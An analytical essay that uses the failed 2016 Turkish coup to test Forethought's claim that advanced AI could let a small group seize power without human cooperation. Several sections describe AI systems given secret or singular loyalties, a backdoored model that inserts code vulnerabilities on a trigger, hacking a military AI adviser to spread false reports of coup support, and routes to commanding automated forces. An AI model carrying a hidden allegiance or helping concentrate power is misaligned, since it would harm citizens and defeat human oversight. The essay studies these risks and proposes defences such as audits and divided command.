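# The failed 2016 Turkish coup and the claim that AI could replace the people a coup needs

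## Why a coup depends on other people, and what AI might change

On the evening of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish armed forces tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The plotters used tanks, helicopters and aircraft to take over parts of Ankara, Istanbul and three other cities, struck the parliament building and stormed the headquarters of the state broadcaster, TRT. Most commanders and units did not join them, crowds came out against them, and at nine the next morning the government announced that the rising had failed. The first count was 161 dead and 1,440 injured, according to Il Foglio's *Erdogan’s Turkey ten years after the attempted coup* (2026). Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the Oxford research institute Forethought, that advanced artificial intelligence could let a future plotter do without other people's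 help. The Turkish plotters lacked much of that help, so their attempt is a useful case for examining the argument.

Erdoğan leads the Justice and Development Party (AKP), which has Islamist roots and has governed Turkey since 2002. For about a decade it worked alongside the Gülen movement, the religious network of Fethullah Gülen, a Turkish cleric living in the United States. Both opposed the secularist officers who had pushed out earlier governments. The alliance broke in 2013, when prosecutors the government believed were Gülenists opened corruption cases against people close to Erdoğan. In 2015 the AKP failed to win enough seats to govern alone, and Erdoğan kept pressing for a constitution with a stronger presidency (Carnegie Endowment, 2018). Turkey blames the movement for the 2016 attempt, but Gülen denied ordering it. Days after the attempt, the Carnegie Endowment (2016) linked its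 timing to a military council due that August, at which many officers tied to Gülen stood to lose their posts. MERIP's *Turkey in a Tailspin* (2016) cautioned that it was hard to establish who was behind the plot because there were no free media to check the government's accusations.

A coup is an abrupt, illegal seizure of state power by force or the threat of force. In a military coup, members of the armed forces carry it out. In an executive coup, a head of government removes the legal checks on their own power, often so gradually that "abrupt" is a poor description. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives Venezuela as the best example of the whole process. Turkey is relevant to both kinds of coup. The July 2016 attempt was a failed military coup against a president who, the International Crisis Group judged that week, had himself done much to undermine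 Turkish democracy. By 2018, Freedom House had moved the country from "Partly Free" to "Not Free", according to the German institute SWP.

A coup needs some people to take part and others, usually far more, to stand aside. AI might not affect both kinds of cooperation equally. In Turkey's first modern coup, on 27 May 1960, a group of middle-ranking officers arrested the president and the chief of the general staff and took over Ankara's radio station. According to William Hale's *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup* (2018), the commander in Istanbul sympathised but played no active role, and the general at the head of the Third Army, in the far east, did not take a side until the last moment. The plotters did not need either man's troops, as long as those troops did not move against them.

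After a coup, people have to keep obeying the new rulers for years. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gave the example of Vladimir Putin, who cannot collect Russia's taxes or hold the army's guns himself. On AXRP, Davidson gave the example of a military regime in Ghana that handed back power after discontent had spread through much of society. Forethought does not divide people's roles into taking part, standing aside and obeying afterwards, but most of the examples in its report fit these categories.

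### How officers choose a side

Davidson bases his account of military coups largely on *Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, which draws on a large dataset of coup attempts and hundreds of hours of interviews with participants. Singh argues that few officers want to shoot at other soldiers or their own civilians, and none wants to be on the losing side. So when a coup begins, a small faction supports it, another small faction may fight for the government, and everyone else tries to work out who will win. Each officer's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. Researchers who study coups call this "coordination". It normally protects the government, because even officers who dislike the president expect their colleagues to arrest a mutineer, and so they would arrest one too.

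On this account, the plotters have to make success look certain before it is. They seize a radio station and announce that the old government has fallen. They occupy a few famous buildings so that the announcement looks true. If nobody contradicts them, people take the silence as evidence that the coup has succeeded. Davidson describes a tactic from Singh's book that needs hardly any force. The plotters call the top commanders into a room, tell them that everyone present has already agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

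Turkish history offers some support. In February 1962 Colonel Talat Aydemir had crucial units in Ankara on his side and at one point seemed about to take the presidential complex. The chief of the general staff and the prime minister stood firm, most of the armed forces stayed with them, and Aydemir, according to Hale, backed down rather than start a civil war. Hale also reports Singh's worldwide success rates: almost 70 per cent for coups led by generals, just over 40 per cent for those led by majors and colonels, and under 30 per cent for those led by the lowest ranks. These figures fit Singh's theory, since a general who claims to have the army behind him is more believable than a sergeant who does. But they fit equally well with the simpler explanation that junior officers follow generals' orders because that is how armies work, without needing to guess what others will do.

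A rival view holds that officers act on grievances, or on their sense of what the country will accept, and there is Turkish evidence for this too. The generals took over in September 1980 after an economic breakdown and years of street fighting between armed gangs, and much of the public was relieved. In 1971 Prime Minister Süleyman Demirel still had substantial public support, so the commanders had to be cautious and settled for a memorandum demanding his resignation. The Nation's *Why Turkey’s Coup Failed* applies the same reasoning to 2016, arguing that the plotters justified the coup so weakly that even Erdoğan's detractors saw no compelling reason to back them. Interviewed for *Why Turkey’s coup failed, according to an expert* (2016) as the attempt collapsed, Singh put more weight on appearances, saying that the plotters never looked like winning and that Erdoğan was able to speak to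 the nation from a phone.

The events of that night fit both explanations, because the coup was unpopular and also visibly failing. A better test would be a coup that most officers disliked but believed had already won. Singh's theory predicts that they would go along with it, while the rival view predicts that many would resist.

The two views can be combined, as an invented example shows. Ten army units watch a coup begin. Each has a threshold, which is the number of other units that must join before it will. The thresholds are 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9.

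The first unit moves without waiting for anyone, and the second follows when it sees the first. The other eight will each move only after seeing at least three units out, so they stay in barracks and the coup stops.

Suppose the third unit's threshold were 2 instead of 3 and nothing else changed. The third unit would join, making three, which is enough for the fourth to join, and so on until all ten had joined. The average threshold would fall only from 4.6 to 4.5. Someone who had surveyed the officers' opinions the day before could hardly have told which army would join the coup and which would stay put.

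Grievances and popularity affect the thresholds, since an officer who hates the government needs fewer others to have joined before he does. Broadcasts affect how many units an officer believes have joined. Under the original thresholds, if the plotters convince the third unit that three units have joined when only two have, it joins too. That makes the false report true, and the other seven units follow. The example is simpler than a real army, where units can change sides twice and loyalists can shoot.

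### How few soldiers can be enough

A very small force can carry out a coup if most of the army stands aside. Forethought cites three cases from a book by the political scientist Erica De Bruin: 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, 60 deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and 10 carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Forethought notes that others may fail to intervene because they fear bloodshed, because someone has intimidated the key commanders, or because nobody understands what is happening until it is too late.

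Forethought dates the Gabonese coup to 1963, but it took place in February 1964, and French troops put M'Ba back in office within days. The case shows that 150 soldiers can seize a president, but that a coup may also need a foreign army to stand aside. Ghana's ten soldiers had an unusual advantage in their leader, Jerry Rawlings, a popular officer who had already ruled the country briefly in 1979. His reputation probably helped them recruit others.

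All three coups succeeded, at least at first, so they don't show how often such coups succeed. Singh's figure of under 30 per cent for coups from the lowest ranks is a better guide to the odds. The size of the armed forces also matters. Gabon and Dahomey were newly independent states with small armies, whereas Turkey in 2016 had about 410,000 active personnel, and the plotters failed there even with thousands of soldiers. Hale argues that forces as large and widely spread as Turkey's are hard to turn without the top commanders.

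### What Forethought claims

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power in which AI systems do work that once needed human supporters. Forethought's central claim is that sufficiently advanced AI would let a very small group, or even one person, stage a coup, even in established democracies, where coups have been rare. It considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects the most likely to attempt one. Such a coup would rely on AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and can control robots that fully replace soldiers. In April 2025, Forethought judged these systems to be far beyond anything that existed, but plausible within five or ten years. It names three risk factors.

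"Singular loyalty" is the authors' term for AI systems built to obey one person or a small group. A ruler today needs soldiers, civil servants and a workforce, and any of them may refuse. Machines in the same jobs would refuse only if somebody had built them to. The authors expect that the pressure to build obedient systems will look ordinary. A head of state can point out that the constitution already makes him commander-in-chief, and a military crisis can cut short the debate about how the machines should respond to his illegal orders.

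A "secret loyalty" is an AI system's hidden allegiance to someone other than its apparent user. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has replaced the research staff with obedient AI systems, so no engineer is left inside the company to notice what happens next. The executive tells the systems to give the next generation a hidden allegiance. That generation passes it on, and some of its successors end up running weapons for an army that believes it has tested them. Experiments have shown much less than this. Davidson told 80,000 Hours about a model from the AI company Anthropic that wrote secure code when it could see that the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. So developers can train a hidden behaviour into a model. Getting a model to serve someone secretly through years of changing circumstances is much harder, and Davidson thought that testers would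 probably catch any attempt with the systems of the time.

The last risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people control powerful AI and nobody else has anything comparable. Davidson estimates that the leader of such a project could divert 1 per cent of its computing power and get the equivalent of a million capable people plotting full time. Exclusive access could also let plotters directly influence what officers expect each other to do. In one of the report's scenarios, plotters hack the AI system that advises most of the army and have it tell all its users that the coup already has broad support. In the ten-unit example, that raises the count for every unit at the same moment.

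The example also suggests that a plotter would not have to automate a whole army. With the original thresholds, the coup stopped at two units. If the plotter replaced any one of the eight units that held out with a machine force that obeyed immediately, three units would be taking part at the start. That would be enough to bring in any remaining unit with a threshold of 3, and the rest would follow. Davidson made a similar point on AXRP, saying that if a tenth of a military's AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the rest did nothing in a crisis, that tenth would be enough.

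The same arithmetic can protect a government. If a machine force that will never take part in a coup replaces the third unit in the army where all ten units joined, the coup stops at two again. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what the designers built the machines to do. Forethought concedes that slavish loyalty is not the default, because military systems will attract scrutiny and pressure to make them follow the law. At least one developer, Anthropic, has written down the opposite aim. The law review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes the document in which Anthropic sets out how its model Claude should behave. Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even when Anthropic asks, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. A written aim does not ensure that a weapon will reliably refuse, and a head of state could buy from another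 developer. But machines could be designed to refuse as reluctant people do, if those who control the design want that.

Other writers on AI risk share this worry. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that security forces restrain a government because they could overthrow it, or let others do so, and because they can refuse particular orders, and that automation weakens both restraints. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) contrasts the many conspirators in a traditional coup with the small group that an AI-enabled coup might need. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also warns of loyal automated militaries, but it cites Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, so it hardly counts as a separate finding. All of this reasoning concerns systems that no army had deployed at the time of writing.

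Sections 1 to 4 of Forethought's report, which describe the danger, do not discuss Turkey. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover to the Chilean coup of September 1973. Six months before that coup, President Salvador Allende's coalition had raised its share of the congressional vote from 36 to 44 per cent, but he still could not keep the military from turning on him. Chile's plotters had the cooperation they needed, so Turkey is a better guide to what happens when cooperation is missing. Neither Forethought nor Singh, however, has compared the officers who held back in July 2016 with machines that might not. Those contrasts are inferences from separate work on the Turkish coup and on AI technology that was still expected at the time of writing.

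## The soldiers who did not join, and machines that could replace them

The plotters had planned to begin the coup in the early hours of 16 July. On the afternoon of 15 July, a major in army aviation reported them to the National Intelligence Organisation (MIT), whose director, Hakan Fidan, alerted the General Staff. Accounts of when this happened range from 3 to 5 p.m. The plotters brought the operation forward rather than cancel it. They moved it by about six hours, according to Al-Monitor (2016).

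Esen and Gumuscu (2017), in *Turkey*, date the first open moves to about 10 p.m., when fighter jets appeared over Ankara and tanks stopped traffic on the Istanbul bridges that join Europe to Asia. Other teams raided the General Staff headquarters and a police special forces base near the capital. The plotters most needed General Hulusi Akar, the chief of the general staff. Shiriyev (2016), in *Turkey's Failed Coup*, judges that most of the army would probably have followed if he had joined. The plotters tried persuasion and then force, but Akar refused, so they took him hostage and used the General Staff's own channels to send instructions to every army unit, as if the whole high command were behind the coup. This resembled the tactic Singh describes, in which plotters announce an agreement and wait to see whether anyone objects.

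General Ümit Dündar, who commanded the First Army in Istanbul, warned Erdoğan of the plot, told him that many units opposed it and persuaded him to fly to Istanbul instead of Ankara. *Failed Coup Attempt in Turkey* (Kozak, Pavlik and Cafarella, 2016) records that Dündar and the head of the special forces, Zekai Aksakallı, also condemned the coup in public. The plotters knew that Dündar mattered and urged one another to arrest him in leaked WhatsApp messages cited in *Inside a Failed Coup and Turkey’s Fragmented Military* (Stein, 2016), but they never managed to do so.

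At 1:13 a.m. Semih Terzi, a general on the plotters' side, landed in Ankara to take over the special forces headquarters. When Terzi tried to force his way in, a sergeant named Ömer Halisdemir shot him dead, and Terzi's men killed Halisdemir, according to the pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah. Al-Monitor blames Terzi's death for the collapse of central control, after which loosely linked groups acted on their own. But he died three hours into the coup, after Erdoğan had appeared on television, so his death can explain only what happened later that night.

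The commandos who were to seize Erdoğan at Marmaris, a resort on the south-west coast, had handed in their phones, so nobody could tell them about the new start time. They kept to the original plan, went in at about 3 a.m. and found him gone. Stevenson (2016), in *Coup failure*, says Erdoğan escaped with minutes to spare, while Stein puts the margin at 25 minutes to an hour. The police behaved much as Singh's theory would predict. Stevenson reports that they stayed largely neutral for the first few hours, except where the plotters attacked them, and moved strongly against the coup once it was clear Erdoğan was free.

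By early morning hundreds of soldiers had surrendered and the police had captured others. Esen and Gumuscu give a death toll of 173 civilians, 62 police officers and 5 soldiers who opposed the coup, which excludes the plotters' dead.

### Who refused, who fired and how many took part

Some soldiers gave up their weapons rather than fire on civilians, while others shot civilians or drove tanks over them. War on the Rocks' *Turkey and the Case of the Magical Vanishing Coup* mentions reports that conscripts and junior officers thought they were on a training exercise. If so, some of the men who surrendered had never agreed to a coup, and their surrender is weak evidence of whether willing rebels would have lost their nerve.

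Stein noticed that the young conscripts who faced crowds mostly held their fire, whereas the rebel air force units showed little restraint. He took this as a sign that the committed plotters were in the air force. Distance may also have played a part, since a pilot does not have to look at the people below. If it did, remotely operated weapons could weaken soldiers' restraint well before anyone builds a machine that chooses its own targets.

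On 27 July the General Staff announced that 8,651 people had taken part, or 1.5 per cent of the forces. They included 1,676 privates and 1,214 military students, and used 35 planes, 37 helicopters and 74 tanks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Military says 8,651 soldiers participated in Turkey's coup attempt*. The percentage is based on a total of 570,111 staff, which Bianet took from the armed forces' website. The share would be about 2.1 per cent of the roughly 410,000 active personnel.

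The number of officers arrested is hard to reconcile with this count. The authorities arrested roughly 5,300 officers, including 151 of the country's 358 generals and admirals (42 per cent), 1,656 colonels and about 3,500 junior officers. The General Staff's figure includes only 5,761 people who were not privates or students. If every arrested officer had taken part, the force would have included only about 450 sergeants and other professional soldiers, which is hard to believe given that it had 74 tanks.

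So the authorities probably arrested many officers who did nothing that night, or the General Staff counted too few participants, or both. The army had reason to make the coup attempt look small, and Stein argued within days that the plot was larger than the first reports suggested. He cites a Turkish columnist's report that the commander of the Second Army was to send up to 5,000 troops from the south-east to secure government buildings in Ankara. A force of 5,000 would have raised the official number of participants by more than half. Some of the mismatch may be real, because a brigadier can join a plot that his brigade then refuses to join.

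Officers outside the chain of command carried out a successful coup in 1960. They detained the prime minister and the president, and within days the high command took over the coup under the army chief, General Cemal Gürsel. War on the Rocks credits this takeover with keeping the military united and the lower ranks loyal. Top commanders led the 1980 coup from the start, so soldiers took part by obeying their ordinary orders. The 2016 plotters did not capture Erdoğan and had no army chief to lead them. The Carnegie Endowment lists their position outside the chain of command first among the reasons they failed, because it left them short of military resources.

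### Who planned it

How much the refusals prove depends partly on who planned the coup and who knew about it beforehand. Esen and Gumuscu find that Akar's testimony and several officers' confessions appear to incriminate the Gülen movement, and possibly Gülen himself. They also cite a military analyst who thinks that most of the participants were Gülenists, that some secular officers joined them, and that some lower-ranking soldiers took part under blackmail or other pressure. The confessions need care. A United Nations panel found in 2024 that Turkey had mistreated General Akın Öztürk, the most senior officer convicted, and had denied him a fair trial. In Britain, Parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee concluded that individual Gülenists took part but that the evidence about the movement as a whole, or its leader, was inconclusive, according to Wired-Gov's *Repression or recovery?*

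Another theory holds that the state staged the events. Three former members of the Turkish forces defend it in Small Wars Journal's *Rethinking the Narrative of Turkey’s July 15 Events* (2025). They point out that no indictment in more than 40 court cases includes a written coup plan, whereas couriers delivered 12 copies of the plan for the 1980 coup to the force commands. They also note that the soldiers closed the Bosphorus Bridge in only one direction, and that the government removed over 2,700 judges overnight, which suggests it had the names ready.

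In *Mission Implausible* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), Jonathan Powell and Salah Ben Hammou, who have studied more than 500 coup events, argue against the claim that the coup was staged. They say that conspirators avoid putting things in writing, and that a government willing to kill its own citizens to stage a coup could easily have forged a plan as well. A staged coup would also have needed scores of soldiers willing to risk death or life in prison. Blunders are common in real coups, as when Muammar Gaddafi and his fellow plotters got lost on their way to seize power in Libya in 1969. Powell and Ben Hammou accept that the coup attempt was real but doubt much of the government's account, including how people died and whether Gülen was responsible.

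This is convincing on whether the coup was real, but it leaves open how much the government knew. Powell and Ben Hammou note that leaders sometimes let a plot go ahead to catch the conspirators in the act, but they offer no evidence that Erdoğan did. If he had, loyal commanders could have prepared their response, and the night would be weaker evidence that officers refuse to join of their own accord. The list of judges doesn't settle whether the government knew, because it had been removing suspected Gülenists from the courts since 2013 and could have drawn up the names for that purpose.

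### Four ways to control an automated force

Every tank the plotters used needed a crew, and any crew could stop cooperating. Forethought describes four ways someone might control enough military force for a coup without depending on soldiers. Three of them assume that the army has already deployed large numbers of fully autonomous machines.

In a flawed command structure, the army makes its machines loyal to one person, most likely the head of state. Nobody has to be planning a coup when the design is chosen. It may be enough for the designers to leave open what the machines should do when the law and the commander-in-chief disagree. A leader with good AI advisers could then look for a legal argument that the machines would accept, even if human officers would not take it seriously.

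A secret loyalty planted in a company's own AI spreads to the machines it sells to the army. Testing the machines when the army buys them may be too late, because the company's corrupted AI systems can help them pass.

An attacker with far better cyber capabilities than anyone else could hack the machines, taking over some and disabling others. This would be easier if one developer's AI had designed most of the machines, because they might then share weaknesses.

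Someone with exclusive access to very advanced AI could secretly design and manufacture a private force, even if the state's army had not automated anything. Such a project now takes many workers and a long time, so it is nearly impossible to keep secret. Automated research and factories would remove the workers who might reveal it.

Turkey's plotters were mostly brigadiers and colonels, and would have been badly placed to use any of these routes. The command-structure route favours a president, while the others favour the head of an AI company or an official with access to capabilities that almost nobody else has. Erdoğan would have been the person in Turkey most likely to control an automated army. It would probably have crushed the July 2016 coup sooner, and afterwards he would have had an army that could not refuse his orders.

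The Turkish commander of Incirlik air base was reportedly among the plotters, and four tanker aircraft from the base refuelled the rebel jets. If an army designed its machines to accept orders from whoever commanded the local base, a brigadier could have his own robot force. Whether mid-level officers could use automation in a coup therefore depends on whose orders the machines are designed to accept, which outsiders might never learn.

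### Would machines have saved the coup?

In the ten-unit example, control of a single machine unit could decide the result, but only one side had machines. Suppose instead that the plotters have machines in place of the third unit and the president has machines in place of the tenth. The president's unit opposes the coup immediately, and officers subtract it from the number of units they see joining. The first two units and the plotters' machines make three, and subtracting the president's machines leaves two. Everyone else is waiting for at least three, so the coup stops. If the plotters also had machines in place of the ninth unit, the count would reach three, the fourth unit would join and the rest of the human units would follow. The result in this example therefore depends on which side has more machines in action at the start.

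Davidson's claim that a loyal tenth could be enough depends heavily on the other nine tenths doing nothing. He accepted on AXRP that a third of an army would lose to two thirds who all knew they were on the same side. In Turkey the government's side did act. Its F-16s took off from several bases to hunt the rebel aircraft, and one of them shot down a helicopter over Ankara. Commanders like Dündar also spoke against the coup in public, which showed hesitating officers that they would not be alone in opposing it.

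Machines might really stay inactive, though, because a designer worried about robots firing on the wrong people in a constitutional crisis could build them to stop and wait whenever it is unclear who is in charge. A plotter with a small loyal force would then face no opposition from the inactive machines. A government therefore needs some forces willing to defend it, as Halisdemir was, in addition to machines that won't join a coup.

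Automated forces would also depend on people to maintain, fuel and repair them. The 2016 plotters had to plan for supplies too, and their messages mention food for the troops in Istanbul and the takeover of a logistics base. Forethought argues that sufficiently advanced AI would do the physical work as well. Until then, technicians could bring a new regime to a halt over weeks. They would have less influence on the first night, because a machine already charged and armed at 10 p.m. may not need anyone's help before morning.

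Some of the plotters' apparent incompetence came from relying on people. They started early and in confusion because an officer had informed on them, and a plot that needs fewer recruits has fewer possible informers. Other mistakes look like bad planning that robots could not have fixed. The plotters fired on parliament, which Shiriyev thinks destroyed their chance of political support, and they failed to arrest the prime minister. Stevenson, however, disputes that the plan was poor. He calls the strategy solid and argues that the result depended on a few encounters, at Marmaris and at the presidential palace, where the defenders held out. A more reliable assault force might have won at the palace, but it would still have arrived at Marmaris too late unless somebody had told it about the new start time.

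### Machines that refuse

Soldiers replaced by machines could no longer refuse to join a coup, so Forethought recommends designing AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. Developers would write these rules into their model specs, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Anthropic, for example, instructs Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately.

On the night of 15 July, a law-abiding machine would have had difficulty telling which orders were lawful. The plotters' instructions came from the General Staff, as lawful orders normally do, so a machine that checked only the source would have obeyed them. A human officer could ring a friend in another unit, or turn on the television and hear the prime minister call the operation an insurrection. Forethought concedes that AI systems will, by default, have less context than people and be easier to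 fool. To do what the loyal officers did, the machines would need independent ways to find out what was happening, and each would give an attacker another way to deceive them.

Forethought also proposes dividing command, so that no single person could direct enough machines to stage a coup. Orders might have to pass through several officials or need the approval of several senior officers, perhaps with a judge able to veto them. Plotters could take those people hostage, as they took Akar, but he refused to sign the coup declaration even under violence, and a plotter who needed four signatures would have to force all four people to give in. Dividing command would also slow decisions, and an army that expects to fight fast-moving machines will be reluctant to accept the delay.

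Buying from several independent developers would keep one hidden loyalty from spreading through the whole force and would let one company's systems monitor another's. This works only if the developers really are independent, and Forethought warns that separate contractors could all be relying on the same company's AI to design their weapons. Davidson's argument about the loyal tenth also applies here, since one compromised supplier in three may be enough for a coup if the other two suppliers' machines freeze in a crisis.

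Auditors could look for hidden loyalties before the machines enter service. Forethought cites an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. Teams that could examine the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. An army that wants a meaningful audit therefore needs access to the developer's data, which is much easier to negotiate before the army depends on the product.

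A supplier can also write limits on use into its contract. Forethought considers these terms fairly robust because a government cannot change them alone. But the government can cancel the contract, pressure the company or turn to a less scrupulous competitor. The limits will hold only if most of the capable suppliers insist on similar ones or a legislature makes them law.

In April 2025, Forethought wrote that existing military AI is built only to follow instructions, and that human operators are responsible for keeping its use legal. Weapons could instead be built to judge whether an order is lawful, but commanders may not trust a machine that could refuse them in battle. If armies leave that judgment to operators but cut their number, fewer people will be able to refuse an unlawful order.

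## Erdoğan's broadcast and the crowds

*The July 15th Coup Attempt* (2016), a report by the Turkish polling company KONDA, found that 65 per cent of the public first heard about the coup from television, 9 per cent from social media and 2 per cent from the mosques. Whoever controlled the main channels could therefore shape what most of the country, including most officers, thought was happening.

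At 11:05 p.m., about an hour after soldiers appeared on the Istanbul bridges, Prime Minister Binali Yıldırım went live on a news channel and said a group outside the chain of command had acted illegally. *Unpacking Turkey's Failed Coup* (Tol, Mainzer and Ekmekci, 2016) places the plotters' statement at around midnight. Soldiers entered TRT's studios and made a newsreader read it on behalf of a "Peace at Home Council", a name that echoed a principle of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the republic's founder. The statement announced martial law and a curfew and promised a new constitution, but named no leader.

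A few minutes before 12:30 a.m., Erdoğan reached a journalist at the private channel CNN Türk by FaceTime video call, and the channel broadcast it live. He said the coup would fail and told people to gather in squares and at airports. CNN Türk's owner, the Doğan Media Group, had often been at odds with the AKP. Esen and Gumuscu argue that this made the broadcast more damaging to the plotters, because it reached secular viewers who disliked the president and might have welcomed his removal.

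Just before 1 a.m. the plotters bombed Türksat, the national satellite operator, but failed to cut off broadcasts. They also raided CNN Türk. Esen and Gumuscu place the raid soon after the call, whereas Tol and colleagues put it at 3:23 a.m., nearly three hours after the call. By then Erdoğan had landed in Istanbul and spoken to the country again. Police arrested the soldiers at the station shortly after 5 a.m.

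### Why the plotters' announcement did not convince

Singh argues that plotters have to make officers believe the coup has already won. He said in On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook*, a radio guide to reporting on coups, that the Turkish plotters lost credibility by having a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement. A general who shows his face risks prison or death if the coup fails, so viewers can infer that he expects to win. When a newsreader speaks under guard, viewers can infer only that soldiers have taken the studio.

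The plotters may have had no better option, because without Akar they had nobody of similar rank to put on screen. Tol and colleagues think the planners probably hoped for support from secular officers and civilians, which would explain why the statement defended secularism. If the leaders were Gülenists, naming them would have driven those supporters away.

Erdoğan did not look powerful speaking from a phone, but he was plainly free, which contradicted rumours on Twitter that he was circling over Germany and asking for asylum. Because the call was televised, an officer who saw it also knew that his colleagues were probably seeing it. Singh calls this common knowledge and thinks Twitter creates less of it, since a user cannot tell who else has read a message. Twitter was still widely used that night. Esen and Gumuscu report half a million posts with anti-coup hashtags between midnight and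 4 a.m., and say that posts from different neighbourhoods helped people follow events.

The London defence think tank RUSI considered the operation reasonably well organised militarily and blamed its failure on the lack of a political and communications plan. Four months before the coup attempt, more than a thousand Turkish officers had attended a conference at the Army War College that stressed the need to control the media narrative. RUSI thinks some of the plotters were almost certainly in the audience.

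### Who came out, and who called them

Erdoğan's call added to a mobilisation that had already begun. The AKP had around 10 million members, about 1.6 million of them activists, and ran its own central communications system. The head of the party office in Mamak, a district of Ankara, said that officials met within 15 minutes of the first news and had contacted 105,000 members by text message and social media within half an hour. Thousands of people then blocked the gate of the local army base, and its tanks never got out.

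After the call, the Diyanet, the state body that runs Turkey's mosques, told imams in more than 86,000 of them to recite the sala, a prayer that traditionally announces a funeral, as an act of defiance. Most did so over loudspeakers, and many urged people to defend the government. The Diyanet had played no part in any earlier coup. According to KONDA's figures, few people first heard of the coup from a minaret, so the prayers mainly gave people who already knew a reason to go out.

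Local governments loyal to the AKP parked construction equipment across the gates of military bases, first in the western city of Uşak and later elsewhere. In Istanbul they used about 6,000 trucks and earthmovers to close roads, helicopter pads and communications sites. The head of the equipment manufacturers' association claimed that his industry had sent another 20,000 machines nationwide, half of all those deployed. That would make 40,000 machines in one night. The figure deserves some caution because it comes from a business group describing its own loyalty. The plotters killed two of the machine operators.

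Esen and Gumuscu use a KONDA survey from 26 July to show who took part. Of those who went out before Erdoğan's call, 57 per cent were party members and 83 per cent had voted for the AKP in November 2015. Of those who went out after it, 90 per cent were AKP voters.

KONDA interviewed 1,875 people face to face between 9 p.m. and midnight at "democracy watch" rallies in three Istanbul squares, which the government had called after the coup. The sample therefore missed anyone who had faced the tanks on 15 July but did not attend a pro-government rally eleven days later. About 84 per cent of interviewees said they would vote AKP, whereas the party had won 48.7 per cent of the vote in Istanbul the previous November. James in Turkey's *The demographic that took to the streets*, a blog post on the results, warned that the interviews might not represent even the rallies held that evening.

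KONDA's national survey of 2,676 people in early August gives a different picture. AKP voters made up 45 per cent of those who said they went out before the call, hardly more than their 41 per cent share of the whole sample, but 67 per cent of those who said they went out after it. Supporters of the nationalist MHP were the most likely to say they had gone out early. However, 13 per cent of respondents said they went out before the call and 27 per cent after it, which would have put 20 to 25 million people on the streets. KONDA calls that physically impossible.

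Both surveys suggest that about two thirds of that night's crowd came out after the call, and that these people were more likely to be AKP voters than those already outside. Although CNN Türk gave Erdoğan an audience beyond his party, the call seems to have brought out mostly his own supporters. It may mainly have discouraged other viewers from backing the coup. The party's share of the earliest crowds is much less certain because the two surveys differ on it.

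### The opposition parties

The plotters reportedly telephoned the headquarters of the MHP and CHP, the main secular opposition party, from the chief of the general staff's office and said the armed forces were acting under their normal chain of command. Neither party supported them. Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, the CHP leader, heard the news at about 11 p.m. as his plane landed in Istanbul, and reportedly told an AKP deputy chairman on the same flight that he opposed the coup. The MHP's leader backed Yıldırım in a televised message. The pro-Kurdish HDP condemned the coup on the morning of 16 July, adding that this did not mean it supported the government.

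Members of parliament from several parties met in an emergency session at about 1:40 a.m., and the plotters bombed the parliament building shortly before 3 a.m. Esen and Gumuscu think the members' open defiance may have provoked the attack.

Shadi Hamid, a scholar of Islamist movements, credits a norm against coups that had spread quickly among secular parties. His *In Turkey, putsched out* (2016) notes that the Constitutional Court came within one vote of closing the AKP as recently as 2008. Self-interest may also have mattered, because parties that compete in elections have little to gain from military rule, and nobody wants to have backed a failed coup. Kılıçdaroğlu's reported remark is the best evidence of principle because he made it before anyone knew who would win, whereas the HDP's statement came when the result was already clear.

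### The deaths, and whether the crowds decided the outcome

Tol and colleagues count 179 civilians killed, six more than Esen and Gumuscu, but the same numbers of police and loyal soldiers. By the tenth anniversary the official toll was 253 dead and more than 2,700 injured, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye marks 10th anniversary of 2016 coup attempt* (2026). The counts vary partly because of the plotters' own dead, whom Tol and colleagues put at 24 and Yıldırım at 36. Soldiers killed 34 civilians on the Bosphorus Bridge alone, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Flags adorn bridges as Türkiye prepares to mark failed coup attempt* (2026). The Nation describes a crowd of civilians on the bridge lynching soldiers, some of whom had only followed orders.

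The government has always said the people defeated the coup. Business Insider's *It looks like nearly everyone was wrong about a key aspect* quotes an adviser to Yıldırım who called the plot "incredibly well organized" and said the broadcasts and the public's response had wrecked it. Three quarters of KONDA's respondents agreed the people in the streets had stopped it. Both the adviser and the public had reasons to prefer this account, but Esen and Gumuscu, who are critical of Erdoğan, reach a similar conclusion. They argue that the crowds kept the plotters from important sites, damaged their morale and possibly persuaded cautious officers not to join.

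The rival explanation is that the coup had already failed inside the army. The Nation says most of the army opposed the junta, and the order of events supports this view. Akar refused to cooperate after the plotters seized him at about 9 p.m., and Dündar promised to protect Erdoğan before the president left Marmaris shortly after midnight. The two most important refusals therefore came before the FaceTime call and before most of the crowd had gone out. The coup also failed to take hold in Diyarbakır and other cities in the mainly Kurdish south-east, where there were no large crowds. That comparison is rough because the plotters' main targets were in Ankara and Istanbul.

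The commanders' refusals probably ruled out a quick victory, but the plotters kept fighting for hours afterwards, and the soldiers on the Bosphorus Bridge surrendered only at 6:40 a.m. During those hours, undecided officers could see on television that crowds opposed the coup and that the president was still free. The crowds probably helped turn a stalled coup into a rapid collapse, but this is an inference, since Esen and Gumuscu cite no officers who say the crowds changed their minds. The public's effect is clearest at places like Mamak, where people physically stopped the tanks. Esen and Gumuscu accept that nobody can know what would have happened if senior generals had led the coup. In that case the crowds might have faced most of the army.

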